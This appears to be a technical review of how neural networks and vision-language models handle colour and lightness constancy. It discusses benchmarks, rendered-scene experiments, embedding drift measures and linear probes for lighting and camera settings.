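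Yue and colleagues then counted only the patches that a model had named correctly under the daylight reference. Seven of the eight models tied at 0.73, and the most advanced ones lost their advantage. But only two or three patches per model qualified, so the tie is based on very few images. Nearly every model was marked wrong on the same three colours, which may mean that some of the reference names, assigned by a formula, were doubtful.

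A better test is one that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) asked people and 12 open-weight models which of two candidates had the same material as a rendered reference object. In some trials, the candidates shared a light that was different from the reference's and differed from each other only in material, so a model had to distinguish the materials as well as discount the light. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right in 79.9% of these trials, and people were right in 77.3%. When the object's shape changed instead of the light, people did better, with 83.1% against 74.1%.

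Another task in the same benchmark asked whether two objects were made of the same material. A model can appear to have good constancy on this task by answering "same" too often. On pairs whose surface properties differed, Qwen3.8-27B answered "same" in 39.5% of the cases where it also reported that the objects differed in both glossiness and metallic appearance. People did so in 14% of such cases. A yes-or-no test therefore needs pairs of different surfaces as well as identical ones, with a separate error rate for each.

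### ConstancyBench and newer models

Sun and colleagues tested 155 vision-language models on ConstancyBench, which measures performance by accuracy alone. The models saw no worked examples. Shape questions were the easiest, with a mean accuracy of 0.723, compared with 0.588 for colour and 0.584 for size. These averages leave out a few outlying models.

The paper gives the number of experiments as 236 in its abstract but 253 in its introduction. The larger number matches its list of materials, which has 223 photographs and videos, 25 items from classic psychology experiments and 5 AI-generated images.

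Larger models did better on colour, but the link was weak. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, and parameter count explained only about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097), compared with 31% for judging the size of objects. Yet the colour questions separated strong from weak models more sharply than the other questions did. Something other than parameter count, perhaps the training data or the image encoder, must account for most of the differences in colour accuracy.

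The two top models the paper names, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. The benchmarks by Yue and colleagues and by Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues cover models from 2026, but they use different tasks, so their results cannot show how much ConstancyBench scores have improved. They suggest that how much models have improved depends on the task. A model with 27 billion parameters now matches people at recognising materials under changed light, while much larger models still misname many colour patches even in daylight.

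### Stable answers from memory

A model can also give a stable answer because it memorized that answer in training. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with classic visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two discs of equal size look unequal because one is surrounded by large discs and the other by small ones. Its test, VI-Probe, includes altered versions of 27 such illusions in which the correct answer is reversed. In the altered Ebbinghaus illusion, the two discs do differ in size. A model that relies on the picture should change its answer.

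Each image came with two opposite questions, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?", and counted as correct only if the model answered both correctly. GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the original illusions but only 4.5% of the altered ones. On matched pictures without the elements that create the illusion, the same kind of alteration lowered its accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. Accuracy fell about twice as much with the illusion present (87 points against 44), which suggests that much of the drop occurred because the model recognised a famous picture.

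Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, lost about 40 points with or without the illusion, so its errors are weaker evidence of a memorised answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions (50.7%) than on the originals (45.5%). All three models averaged close to 48% over original and altered images, so the average hid these differences.

Sun, Li and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the picture carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. They interpret the gain as a sign that memory had been suppressing GPT-5's visual ability. But a model that switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce a similar pattern, so the gain alone is weak evidence that GPT-5 had detected the change.

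VI-Probe altered drawings, not the light on a scene, but its result matters for constancy tests because a model may have seen well-known test images and their answers during training. A model could therefore answer the 25 classic items in ConstancyBench from memory. It could do the same with questions about objects that have a typical colour. For example, a model can answer "yellow" for a banana under any lamp without using the colours in the image. A banana painted blue would expose this, because the remembered answer would be wrong.

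### What scores based on answers leave out

A model that estimates the lighting and a model that only compares neighbouring surfaces can give the same answer to every image in a test. Both would then have the same accuracy, flip rate and constancy index, even though only the first has to represent the lighting.

Researchers can learn somewhat more by removing cues from the scene. In one condition, Heidari-Gorji and colleagues kept the light reflected by the leaf under the lizard the same colour under every lamp, so the leaf gave no clue to the lamp's colour. If the constancy index falls in such a condition, the model's answer must have depended on that clue. But the fall doesn't show whether the model used the leaf to estimate the light or only compared the leaf with the lizard.

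The choice of test images also limits what the measurement covers. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues gave their four test lights equal total power, so the colour of the light changed but its strength hardly did. A network could therefore score a perfect 1.0 without having to handle the noise in a photograph taken at dusk.

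## Experiments with controlled scenes

In a computer-rendered scene, researchers can change the light and keep everything else the same. They can also render scenes that could not exist in reality, such as an object lit by one lamp in a room lit by another. A network's errors on these images indicate where it gets its information about the light.

### A room under 279 lights

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, rendered a plain room with a lamp in the ceiling and six coloured patches on the back wall. Each picture showed a single object floating in the room at a random position and angle. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and a matte surface with the reflectance of one of the 1,600 Munsell chips. The network had to identify the chip.

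The lamp had the spectrum of one of 279 natural lights, 43 of them standard daylights and 236 measured in forests. The researchers scaled every spectrum to the same peak, so the lights differed much more in colour than in strength. They converted each picture directly into the responses of the three types of human cone, without simulating camera noise.

They trained two versions of a small network, with ten copies of each. DeepCC learned from pictures under varied light, and Deep65 from pictures under a single standard daylight. DeepCC could not succeed by matching raw colours, because the lights varied with a standard deviation of 8.55 ΔE, while neighbouring chips were typically only 7.3 ΔE apart. On pictures held back from training, DeepCC identified the exact chip 76% of the time and Deep65, tested under its one light, 86%, compared with 0.06% for guessing.

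The main test used 330 of the chips and four new lights (yellow, blue, green and red). DeepCC's median accuracy was 80%, and its constancy index was above 0.83 in three quarters of cases. Deep65's median accuracy was 0%, and most of its errors were larger than the shift in the light. Both versions had the same architecture and were shown the same room, so DeepCC's constancy came from the varied light in its training.

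DeepCC did better under lights similar to those in its training data. The yellow and blue test lights had colours that occur in daylight, while the green and red ones were outside the training range. The mean index was 0.86 under yellow light but 0.64 under red. Both lights are equally far from grey, and neither makes the scene much darker, so the red pictures probably contain about as much information as the yellow ones. The network's expected error was higher under red light mainly because it had not been trained on such light, a kind of risk that an internal measure of darkness or noise would not detect.

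### Removing and falsifying cues

Flachot and colleagues then tested DeepCC on altered scenes without retraining it. The last row of this table comes from their 2020 preprint, and the other rows come from the published version.

| Scene | Median accuracy | Median error (ΔE) | Median index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 0 | 1.0 |
| No coloured patches | 40% | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Patches as they look under standard daylight | 25% | 5.6 | about 0.22 |
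| Object pasted into a room under standard daylight | 0% | 11.4 | −0.46 |
| Object in a black void | 0% | 36.7 | −3.9 |

Without the patches, DeepCC still corrected for much of the light on a typical picture, but the index was below −0.43 on a quarter of the pictures. Accuracy fell by 20% in one of the ten copies and by 60% in another, although they had the same architecture and training data. Covering the red patch alone reduced accuracy by 9.9% on average, while covering the white one reduced it by 0.1%, so the network had come to rely on particular coloured surfaces.

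In the wrong-background test, the researchers cut out an object pictured under one of the four test lights and pasted it into the same room under standard daylight, so everything around the object indicated the wrong light. DeepCC's median error rose to 11.4, almost the same as Deep65's 11.3 on the same pictures. An observer who measured the object's colour perfectly and made no correction would have a median error of 9.4. DeepCC seems to have treated the room's light as the object's light and attributed the remaining colour to the surface.

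An earlier version of the test, reported in the preprint, supports this reading. Flachot and colleagues lit the room with lights drawn at random from the 279. The more the room's light differed from the object's, the larger the network's error (a correlation of 0.59).

The altered scene most relevant to input quality is the one with the wrong background, because it misleads the network, which must still choose one of the 1,600 chips. The network's error grows from 0 to 11.4, so a network that tracked its expected error would have to reflect this increase somehow, for example by giving its chosen chip a lower probability.

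It is unknown whether DeepCC did so. Its output layer computes a probability for every chip, but neither version of the study reports these probabilities, and the accuracy scores use only the ranking of the chips. The code and images are public, so other researchers could check.

However, a network would have difficulty assigning low confidence to its answer in this case. A grey object under yellow light, pasted into a neutral room, looks much like a yellowish object that belongs there. The picture contains little evidence of the mismatch beyond small inconsistencies, such as in the light that the walls and the object reflect onto each other. A network could be well calibrated on ordinary pictures and still give a wrong answer with high confidence on this one.

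The other altered scenes would be fairer tests of confidence. Removing the patches takes away evidence without adding anything false, so a calibrated network should spread its probability over more chips. The black void looks unlike any picture in the training data. Its index of −3.9 means the typical error was about five times the shift in the light, so failure to correct for the light cannot be the main cause. A network with any internal measure of its own reliability should have low confidence on such pictures.

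### Grey world and other correction rules

Before neural networks, most methods for colour constancy estimated a single colour for the light and then divided every pixel by it, channel by channel. This division is the von Kries correction. The methods differ in how they estimate the light:

- **Grey world** uses the average colour of the picture.
- **White patch** uses the brightest pixel, or the highest value in each channel.
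- **Shades of grey** uses an average that gives bright pixels more weight.
- **Grey edge** averages the colour differences at edges, so that a large plain surface has less influence. **Weighted grey edge** gives strong edges more weight.

For N pixels with values x in one channel, the average in shades of grey is

(Σxᵖ / N)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the estimate is the grey-world average. As p grows, it approaches the maximum, which is the white-patch estimate. For three pixels with red values of 10, 20 and 90, the estimate is 40 for p = 1, about 75 for p = 6, and 90 in the limit.

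On the normal test pictures, grey world was the best of the three classical rules that Flachot and colleagues tried, with a median index of 0.48. White patch did poorly, probably because a pale object near the camera was often the brightest thing in the picture. When the researchers gave the von Kries correction the true colour of the lamp, its median index was still only 0.65, compared with 1.0 for DeepCC.

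A perfect estimate of the lamp's colour was not enough, because the light on an object also depends on the object's position and on reflections from the walls. DeepCC must therefore do something other than estimate one colour for the whole picture and divide by it. It could estimate the light near the object, or only compare the object with its surroundings.

### Constancy from layer to layer

To find out where constancy arises in DeepCC, Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of its five layers to identify the chip. The constancy index of these probes rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Without the coloured patches, the index rose just as fast through the first two layers but more slowly after that, which suggests that the network starts to use the patches at the third layer.

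All of these probes read out the surface colour. The results are compatible with the network either discarding information about the light as constancy rises or keeping it alongside the corrected colour. A probe for the colour of the lamp could have tested which it does.

To examine how the networks arrange colours internally, the researchers also measured how much the activity in a layer differed between each pair of chips. They used these differences to position the chips in three dimensions, then rotated the result to fit the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and strength of colour. The fit explained 63% of the variance in DeepCC's first layer and 91% in its fourth. Training did not reward this match, because it penalised confusing two similar chips as much as confusing two very different ones.

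Four other architectures had better constancy than DeepCC but arranged colours differently, scoring at most 53% on the same measure. Flachot and colleagues mainly contrast DeepCC with two of the four, which are ResNets and have shortcut connections that let information skip layers. But the 53% came from VGG-11, a plain convolutional network without shortcuts, so the type of network does not fully explain the difference. The four also made almost no use of the coloured patches, though they failed on the wrong background as DeepCC did. Networks with similarly high constancy can therefore use different cues and have different internal representations, so a record of light or quality in one would be weak evidence of a record in another.

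### People and a network in virtual reality

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared people and a network on richer scenes, an office and a landscape with cliffs, trees and a lake. Ten people chose among the lizards in each scene. The network had already learned from other rendered images. The researchers then trained the output half of the network on normal pictures of the two scenes, but never on scenes with a cue disrupted.

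They disrupted the cues in four ways. They put the lizard on a leaf that reflected the same colour under every lamp, added a bright object that always looked white, added coloured objects to offset the colour of the light, or changed the colours of the existing objects so that the scene's average colour shifted in the opposite direction to the light's. The table gives the change in the constancy index in percentage points, as a statistical estimate for people and a plain average for the network.

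| Disrupted cue | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the leaf under the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Brightest surface | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
| Scene average, by changing existing objects | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |

Changing the colours of existing objects caused the largest loss for both people and the network. (For people indoors, the plain average loss was 75.7 points.) Like the wrong background, this manipulation makes the surroundings hide the change in the light. People are therefore vulnerable to the same kind of misleading input. The score depends only on which lizard they chose, so it doesn't measure whether they felt less sure.

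Heidari-Gorji and colleagues measured how closely each method followed people's average scores, using a coefficient that requires the actual values to match, not just their order. They divided it by a measure of how well people agree with each other. In their February 2026 preprint, the network scored 0.76 and the best classical rules, shades of grey and weighted grey edge, scored about 0.57. In the version published in May, these figures are 1.1 and about 0.82.

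The scores rose between the two versions because they are divided by a measure of agreement between people, which fell from 0.931 to 0.632, not because the methods improved. Without that division, the network scores about 0.7 and the best rules slightly over 0.5 in both versions. A score above 1 is possible because the average of ten people is less erratic than any one of them and so easier to predict.

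Most of the network's advantage came from the outdoor scene, a landscape. There, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, compared with 0.49 for weighted grey edge and 0.35 for shades of grey. Indoors, the three correlations were close, at 0.79, 0.77 and 0.76 respectively. The comparison also favoured the network somewhat, because it had trained on normal pictures of both scenes, whereas the classical rules do not learn from examples.

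Averaging results across lamps can make a simple rule like grey world look better than it is. In the landscape, its index was about 117 to 123% under green and yellow light but below 15% under blue and red. Grass and trees gave the scene a green average colour, which happened to suit the rule under some lamps.

The network also differed from people in ways that a single agreement score does not show. Adding coloured objects to the landscape lowered the network's performance by 64 points and people's by only 11. In a second experiment, 16 people saw the lizards on leaves of four colours. Keeping the leaf's colour fixed lowered their performance only when the lamp's colour was opposite to the leaf's. With a purple leaf indoors, they lost about 26 points under yellow light and none under blue. The network lost nearly the same amount whether the lamp's colour was similar or opposite to the leaf's.

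Heidari-Gorji and colleagues argue that their network resembles people because it estimates surface colours directly and, unlike most other methods, does not first estimate the light. This describes the output they trained the network to produce, but its inner layers could still estimate the light first. The researchers leave open which computations the network learned.

### Changing the strength of the light

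The rendered room and the virtual-reality scenes mainly test changes in the colour of the light, not in its strength or in the noise. Researchers at York University in Toronto did vary the strength of the light in their work on lightness.

Flachot, Patel and colleagues rendered grey scenes with a weak, even light and a lamp at one of five strengths, from off to more than eight times as strong as the even light. Observers adjusted a patch under the lamp until it looked as pale as another patch, which a large sphere shaded from the lamp. People's constancy was weak, with an average Thouless ratio of 0.32. At that level, someone matching a shaded patch with a reflectance of 0.4 would set a patch under four times as much light to about 0.16, compared with 0.1 if they made no correction for the lighting. The researchers think the artificial scenes and the flat screen may have contributed to the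 weak constancy.

The York network had better constancy than people. It relied mostly on shading and shadows, while people relied mostly on the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings. People's scores changed little when the researchers removed shading and shadows, and some people did not notice that the shadows were missing.

Unlike DeepCC, this network had to estimate the strength of the light across the scene as well as the reflectances. It therefore represents the lighting by design, and its estimates of the light can be right or wrong. But the researchers did not train it to estimate the noise in the image or its own chance of error.

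In *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness and Illusion*, Patel, Murray and colleagues (2025) took four encoders that had learned to classify images or judge depth, and trained a decoder on each to estimate reflectance from grey images. The estimates were only slightly less accurate with frozen encoders than with encoders trained alongside the decoders. Features learned for other tasks therefore keep much of the information needed to separate surface reflectance from lighting. However, the decoders were more powerful than linear probes and may have done much of the separating themselves.

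The same networks also made errors that resemble human lightness illusions, such as the one in which a grey patch looks paler on a dark background than on a light one. In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) had reported similar errors in small networks that learned to predict reflectance in artificial scenes under uneven light. They attribute the errors to ambiguity in the images, which the networks resolve according to past experience. Like the wrong background, an illusion can mislead a network even when the image is sharp and free of noise.

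A model that does well on one set of rendered scenes may not do well on others. In *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, Murray, Brainard and colleagues found that an earlier network handled small variations on its training images well but failed a lightness-matching task with unfamiliar images. The network also failed to reproduce several human illusions.

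The York experiment most relevant to signal quality is about noise. Ray tracing, a common way to render realistic images, follows a limited number of random light paths, which leaves some grain in the picture. The amount of grain varies with the strength of the light. Flachot, Patel and colleagues found that a network could learn to use this grain to achieve lightness constancy, but the grain had no effect on people's performance.

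Some of the constancy of other networks trained on ray-traced scenes may therefore come from grain. Grain is probably not the main explanation for DeepCC's constancy, because that constancy disappeared in the wrong-background test, even though a pasted object would keep any grain it had under its original light.

The grain experiment also suggests that a network can be sensitive to noise and use it in its answers. Photon noise in photographs offers a similar cue. But the York network used the noise as evidence about the light. To track signal quality, it would also have to represent that a noisier image contains less information about the surface.

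## How far internal features move when the answer stays the same

The York experiment detected a network's sensitivity to noise through its answers. When a model's answers stay the same, researchers have to examine its internal features. The simplest method is to give the model two versions of a picture and measure the distance between their embeddings, which is called the representation drift.

### Measuring drift

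Most studies compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| is the length of a. Suppose a model's embeddings contain only two numbers each, (3, 4) for the noon photograph of the mug and (4, 3) for the dusk photograph. Then a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04.

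A similarity of 0.96 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the embeddings of unrelated images can also be similar. If a photograph of a bicycle has the embedding (5, 0), its similarity to the noon photograph is 15/25 = 0.6 and its distance is 0.4. In that case, the change from noon to dusk moved the embedding 10% as far as switching to the bicycle photograph would.

Cosine distance ignores length, so the distance between (6, 8) and (3, 4) is zero. It also grows with the square of the angle when the angle is small, which makes small movements look even smaller. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of about 11°, and a distance of 0.08 to about 23°.

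Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of images instead of pairs. Shovo, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *AquaProbe*, a study of underwater vision, use its linear form. X is a table with one row for each scene's embedding in clear conditions, and Y is the same table for the altered conditions. After subtracting the average from each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the scenes have the same arrangement relative to each other in both tables, apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale.

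CKA subtracts the mean from each set of embeddings, so it cannot detect a shift that all scenes share. If dim light added the same vector to every embedding, CKA would stay at exactly 1, even though that vector might be an excellent indicator of the lighting.

### Stable answers and moving embeddings

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested eight vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 families. Its main experiments shifted, cropped, rescaled or rotated the pictures, or printed text on them, such as "Answer is B", that always named an option the model had not chosen. These experiments did not change the lighting.

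The most detailed results are for the smallest Qwen model, which has 2 billion parameters. On the unaltered pictures, it answered 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The table shows how often each alteration changed the model's answer and how far it moved the embedding on average, as a share of the distance between unrelated images.

| Alteration | Answer changed | Drift |
|---|---|---|
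| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rotation by 30° | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text naming an answer | 19.2% | 77.7% |

Any single alteration usually left the answer unchanged, but 37.6% of the pictures had at least one altered version that changed it. Text overlays stand out because they left the answer unchanged in about four cases out of five, yet moved the internal features, on average, most of the distance that separates unrelated pictures.

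The 78% figure overstates how far the features moved when the answer stayed the same. It comes from an embedding of the answer the model wrote in its own words, so it includes changes in wording. It also averages over all the pictures, including those where the model switched to another option. An embedding taken before the model starts to answer excludes changes in wording, and the text overlays still reduced its cosine similarity to 0.866, compared with 0.989 for shifts. The effect also varies between models. The text moved the embeddings of the two Gemma models only about 20% as far as an unrelated picture would.

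These embeddings come from the last layer of the language model, not from the vision encoder. Printed text gives the language model a sentence to interpret, and random text of the same size changed only 6.4% of answers. Much of the embeddings' movement may therefore reflect the meaning of the text rather than how well the model can make out the scene.

The larger models were more accurate but changed their answers on more pictures. From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 4-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, and the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 37.6% to 47.6%. From the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 12-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, and that share rose from 47% to 67%.

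The evidence that larger models also drift more is weaker. Rotation moved the answer embedding by a cosine distance of 0.057 in the larger Gemma model and 0.045 in the smaller one. But unrelated pictures were also further apart in the larger model (0.314 against 0.229), so the drift was 18% of that distance in the larger model and 20% in the smaller one.

A small supplementary test altered 100 pictures in software. Adjusting brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8% of the smallest Qwen model's answers, compared with 2.9% for random noise, 4.3% for motion blur and 8.0% for ordinary blur. This order suggests that losing detail affects this model's answers more than a change in overall brightness does, but the alterations were not matched for strength, and the test recorded only answers, not internal features.

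### Light and degradation in DINOv2

*PI-Light* makes this kind of comparison for embeddings. Its relighting model has to change the light in a photograph without changing the scene, so training penalizes differences between the DINOv2 features of the original and relit images. This penalty makes sense only if the features respond weakly to light, which the researchers checked on four images.

| Difference between the two images | Cosine similarity | Angle |
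|---|---|---|
| Light only (two pairs) | 0.980 and 0.971 | 12° and 14° |
| Degradation only | 0.898 | 26° |
| Light and degradation | 0.877 | 29° |

A new light barely moved the features, while a degraded picture under the same light moved them about twice as far in angle. This suggests that an encoder can respond differently to a change in lighting than to a loss of signal quality. Such an encoder could have good constancy and still respond clearly when a picture gets worse.

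Four images cannot establish this, however. The degradation came from a high "guidance" setting in the image generator, not from noise or blur. This setting makes the output follow the generator's inputs more closely and can introduce artefacts. There is also no common scale for comparing the strength of a light change with that of a degradation, so a harsher lamp might have reversed the order. The researchers chose this layer of DINOv2 because it worked well for their purpose, and other layers may respond more to light. They give no distance between unrelated images, which would indicate whether 0.98 is high for this encoder.

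Comparing three of the images tests whether light and degradation move the features at right angles to each other. Only the light differs between images 1 and 2, only the degradation between 2 and 3, and both between 1 and 3. If the movements are perpendicular, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distances for the first two pairs should add up to that for the third. The mean squared difference was 0.0510 for light and 0.2698 for degradation, a total of 0.3208. The measured value for both together was 0.3151, so the two movements were almost perpendicular.

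If this held across many scenes, a readout could measure degradation with little interference from the lighting. But a single triangle is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

### Rendered lamps and real daylight

Larger tests of how light affects frozen encoders have used a game engine and a drone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Leinberger (2026) used Unreal Engine 5 to render 3D objects while changing one of five factors at a time: camera position, material, background, fog or light. The lighting was natural, nearly dark, red, green, blue or yellow. Each condition had 160 images. DINOv2's label for a rendered object came from the ordinary photographs with the closest embeddings.

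Lighting had little effect on the large DINOv2 model's accuracy, which ranged from 43.8% under natural light to 48.1% in near-darkness, a difference of seven images. Camera position changed its accuracy by 25.6 percentage points and material by 21.3. The older ResNet-50 was less stable, with an accuracy of 10.0% under red light and 21.3% in near-darkness.

Leinberger suggests that dim light helped because it hid the background and surface texture but left the object's outline visible. A dark rendering may also lack the photon noise of a dark photograph. The result is therefore better evidence about lighting condition than about signal quality.

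Leinberger also examined the direction in which a change of light moves the embeddings. For each object, Leinberger took the difference between its embeddings under two lights, then averaged the cosine similarity of these differences over all pairs of objects. This average, the "equivariance score", is 1 if the change of light moves all the objects' embeddings in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

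The score does not depend on how far the embeddings move, though the thesis often treats a high score as a sign that they move a lot. A tiny shift scores 1 if it is in the same direction for every object, and a large shift scores about 0 if the direction differs for each object. A low score therefore does not show that an encoder is insensitive to light.

The score is still informative, because a readout that works on new scenes needs a direction that the scenes share. For changes of light, the score was 0.16 for the large DINOv2 model and 0.53 for the large CLIP model. Even 0.16 may be enough for a readout, since it means roughly a sixth of the squared movement lies along a common direction.

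Further training on labelled photographs raised the DINOv2 score to 0.68 but lowered the CLIP score to 0.19. The drop for CLIP weakens the thesis's conclusion that such training generally makes features more sensitive to their surroundings. The fourfold rise for DINOv2 had little effect on its answers, as its accuracy varied by 5.0 points across the lights, compared with 4.3 before. The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because the thesis labels the same DINOv2 results as "base" in one place and "large" in another.

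In *Probing the lighting sensitivity of image encoders with repeat drone imagery*, Doherty, Gurinas and colleagues collected drone images of one site in real daylight at three times on a single day, so that the shadows and the colour of the light changed while the plants stayed the same. They identified the directions in the DINOv2 and DINOv3 embeddings that varied mostly with the light, then removed them step by step and predicted plant height from what was left.

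The predictions stayed about equally good until the team had removed more than 80% of the variation due to light. After that they got sharply worse, and the error jumped when the team removed all of that variation. Daylight therefore moves these encoders' embeddings, mostly in ways unrelated to plant height.

Doherty and colleagues conclude that the last part of the variation contains useful cues from texture and colour. Shadows could be among them, because the length of a plant's shadow depends on both the sun and the plant's height. In that case, no method could remove every effect of the light without discarding information about the scene.

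### Drift from layer to layer under water

Water changes an image more drastically than the time of day does. It absorbs some colours faster than others, and it scatters surrounding light into the camera, which washes out contrast. It therefore affects both lighting condition and signal quality. Shovo and colleagues simulate it separately for red, green and blue with

I = J t + B (1 − t), where t = Nᶻ

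J is the pixel value without water, B is the colour of the scattered light, N is the share of light that passes through each metre, and z is the distance in metres. If 80% passes through each metre, 41% is left after four metres.

The team rendered 40 versions of each of 1,449 indoor scenes, covering ten types of water at four ranges. They passed the clear and underwater versions through frozen DINOv2, CLIP and SAM encoders (SAM outlines objects) and measured the difference between their features as 1 − CKA after each block of layers.

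This gap grew with depth and levelled off near the last blocks. A change that enters early carries through to every later block, so a large gap in the last blocks doesn't mean they are the most sensitive. For example, if the gap is 0.10 after block 3, 0.30 after block 4 and 0.35 after block 5, then block 4 added 0.20 and block 5 only 0.05. When Shovo and colleagues calculated these increases, the average peaked between the third and fifth blocks in all three encoders. The comparison is approximate because each block has its own feature space.

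The peak also moved, from block six in clear water at short range to block two in the murkiest water at long range. The size of the gap depended on which colours the water removed. In clear ocean water, which absorbs red light first, restoring the red channel to its original values reduced the gap by 0.171, and restoring the blue channel reduced it by 0.031. In the murkiest coastal water, restoring blue reduced the gap more than restoring red did (0.312 against 0.198).

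A test on real underwater photographs supports looking at how much the gap increases at each block, rather than how much has accumulated by then. The team added a small trainable module to one block of DINOv2 at a time and measured how much it improved scene labelling. The improvement tended to be larger at blocks where the gap increased more (a rank correlation of 0.82) and smaller at blocks where the accumulated gap was larger (−0.71). These figures are uncertain because DINOv2 has only twelve blocks, but the two measures are clearly highest in different parts of the network.

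Shovo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on features from the second block. It sorted rendered images into three groups of water conditions with 91.3% accuracy, so information about the image's condition is available very early in the network. The test images had new ranges but the same ten water types and the same simulation, so the classifier might do worse in a real sea. The classifier may also have used information that the measured gap leaves out, because CKA doesn't measure shifts that all scenes share.

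### What movement does and does not establish

Tracking requires some movement, because a network can't distinguish the noon and dusk photographs if they produce exactly the same activity throughout it. But the movement may occur anywhere in the network, so a lack of drift at the last layer does not rule out tracking. Activity in an early block can differ with the light even if the final embedding is the same for both photographs.

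A model's embeddings can record the lighting even if they drift only slightly when it changes. Suppose the embeddings have three numbers, and dim light changes the mug's from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 0.5). The cosine similarity is 0.995, which most researchers would describe as stable. But if the third number is 0 for every scene in bright light and 0.5 for every scene in dim light, that number is enough to tell the two apart every time. The similarities of 0.97 to 0.98 in *PI-Light* are therefore compatible with a clear record of the light in DINOv2.

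Features can also move a long way without representing image quality, for example when someone prints a sentence on a sharp picture. Changes in light could move each scene's features in a different direction. The average distance would then be large, but a readout would have no common signal to use on new scenes.

The amount of movement is also a poor predictor of whether the answer will change. *Same Answer, Different Representations* measured the sum of squared distances between the features of neighbouring image patches. Text overlays reduced this sum by an average of 33.9 over all pictures and 34.3 over those whose answer changed. For rotation, the reductions were 72.7 and 66.8. The gaps between these averages are tiny compared with the standard deviation across pictures, which was about 60 for text and 100 for rotation. The study nevertheless associates changed answers with larger internal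 changes.

Drift also cannot be a model's record of quality, because researchers calculate it from both the noon and dusk photographs, and a model that receives only the dusk photograph cannot calculate it. To track quality, the model needs an internal quantity, computed from the dusk photograph alone, that indicates the loss of quality.

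## What can be read out of frozen models about light and image condition

A linear probe can test whether a frozen model represents the lighting or condition of an image, because it takes the embedding of a single photograph as input. Ramos and colleagues trained probes on 47 frozen encoders to measure how much the encoders retain about the camera and settings used to take a photograph. The encoders were 24 contrastive image-text models, 11 supervised classifiers and 12 self-supervised models.

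### A probe experiment step by step

For exposure time, which is how long the shutter stays open, the experiment had six steps:

1. The team downloaded 356,459 photographs from the website Flickr, along with the settings that each camera had stored in the file. They took at most ten photographs per user per month.
2. They grouped the photographs into 16 exposure times, from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second, and cut the larger groups down to the size of the smallest.
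3. They split the photographs into a training set and a test set, with no photographer in both.
4. They ran every photograph through the frozen encoder and stored its embedding.
5. They trained a linear classifier to predict the exposure time from the embedding. For an embedding of 768 numbers, this classifier has 16 × 768 weights and 16 constants, or 12,304 adjustable numbers in all.
6. They counted how often the classifier was right on the test set, where guessing would give 6.25%.

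Step 3 prevents a probe from using the location as a shortcut. A wedding photographer may take hundreds of pictures in one hall with the same settings, and a probe trained on some of them could recognise the others by the hall.

The team repeated the procedure for ISO (16 values from 50 to 3,200), aperture (17 values from f/1.8 to f/11), focal length, and camera maker and model.

### Hiding the subject

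Different photographers may still use similar settings for similar subjects. Ramos and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may tend to shoot night scenes at high ISO. A probe for ISO could do well just by telling night from day. To prevent this, the team masked the central 95% of each picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that leaves a frame about three pixels thick, which is too little for the encoders to recognise objects.

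The probes still identified the camera's maker more often than chance, which is 11% with nine makers. They were right more than 20% of the time for every contrastive encoder, and more than 30% for some. Accuracy stayed below 20% for some supervised encoders and didn't pass 30% for any self-supervised encoder.

The results for exposure time and ISO are weaker. Ramos and colleagues published them as bar charts without exact figures. The scales end at about 12% for exposure time and 14% for ISO, so the best probes were right roughly twice as often as guessing. An answer one step away counts as just as wrong as one at the far end of the range. With the whole photograph visible, the scales extend to about 14% and 18%, which suggests that a photograph's subject provides some information about the settings.

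The ranking of the encoders depended on how the team prepared the photographs. In the first version of the study, self-supervised encoders were close to chance on masked photographs. In the revised version, the team resized and cropped the photographs the same way for every encoder, and masked them after cropping instead of before. The self-supervised encoders then beat chance and were the best on some labels.

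The original order of steps may explain the earlier result. Masking the central 90% of a picture leaves a frame about 2.6% of the picture's width on each side. A common preparation shrinks pictures to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which cuts 6.25% off each side. If the pictures were masked before this preparation, the encoder would have received a blank picture.

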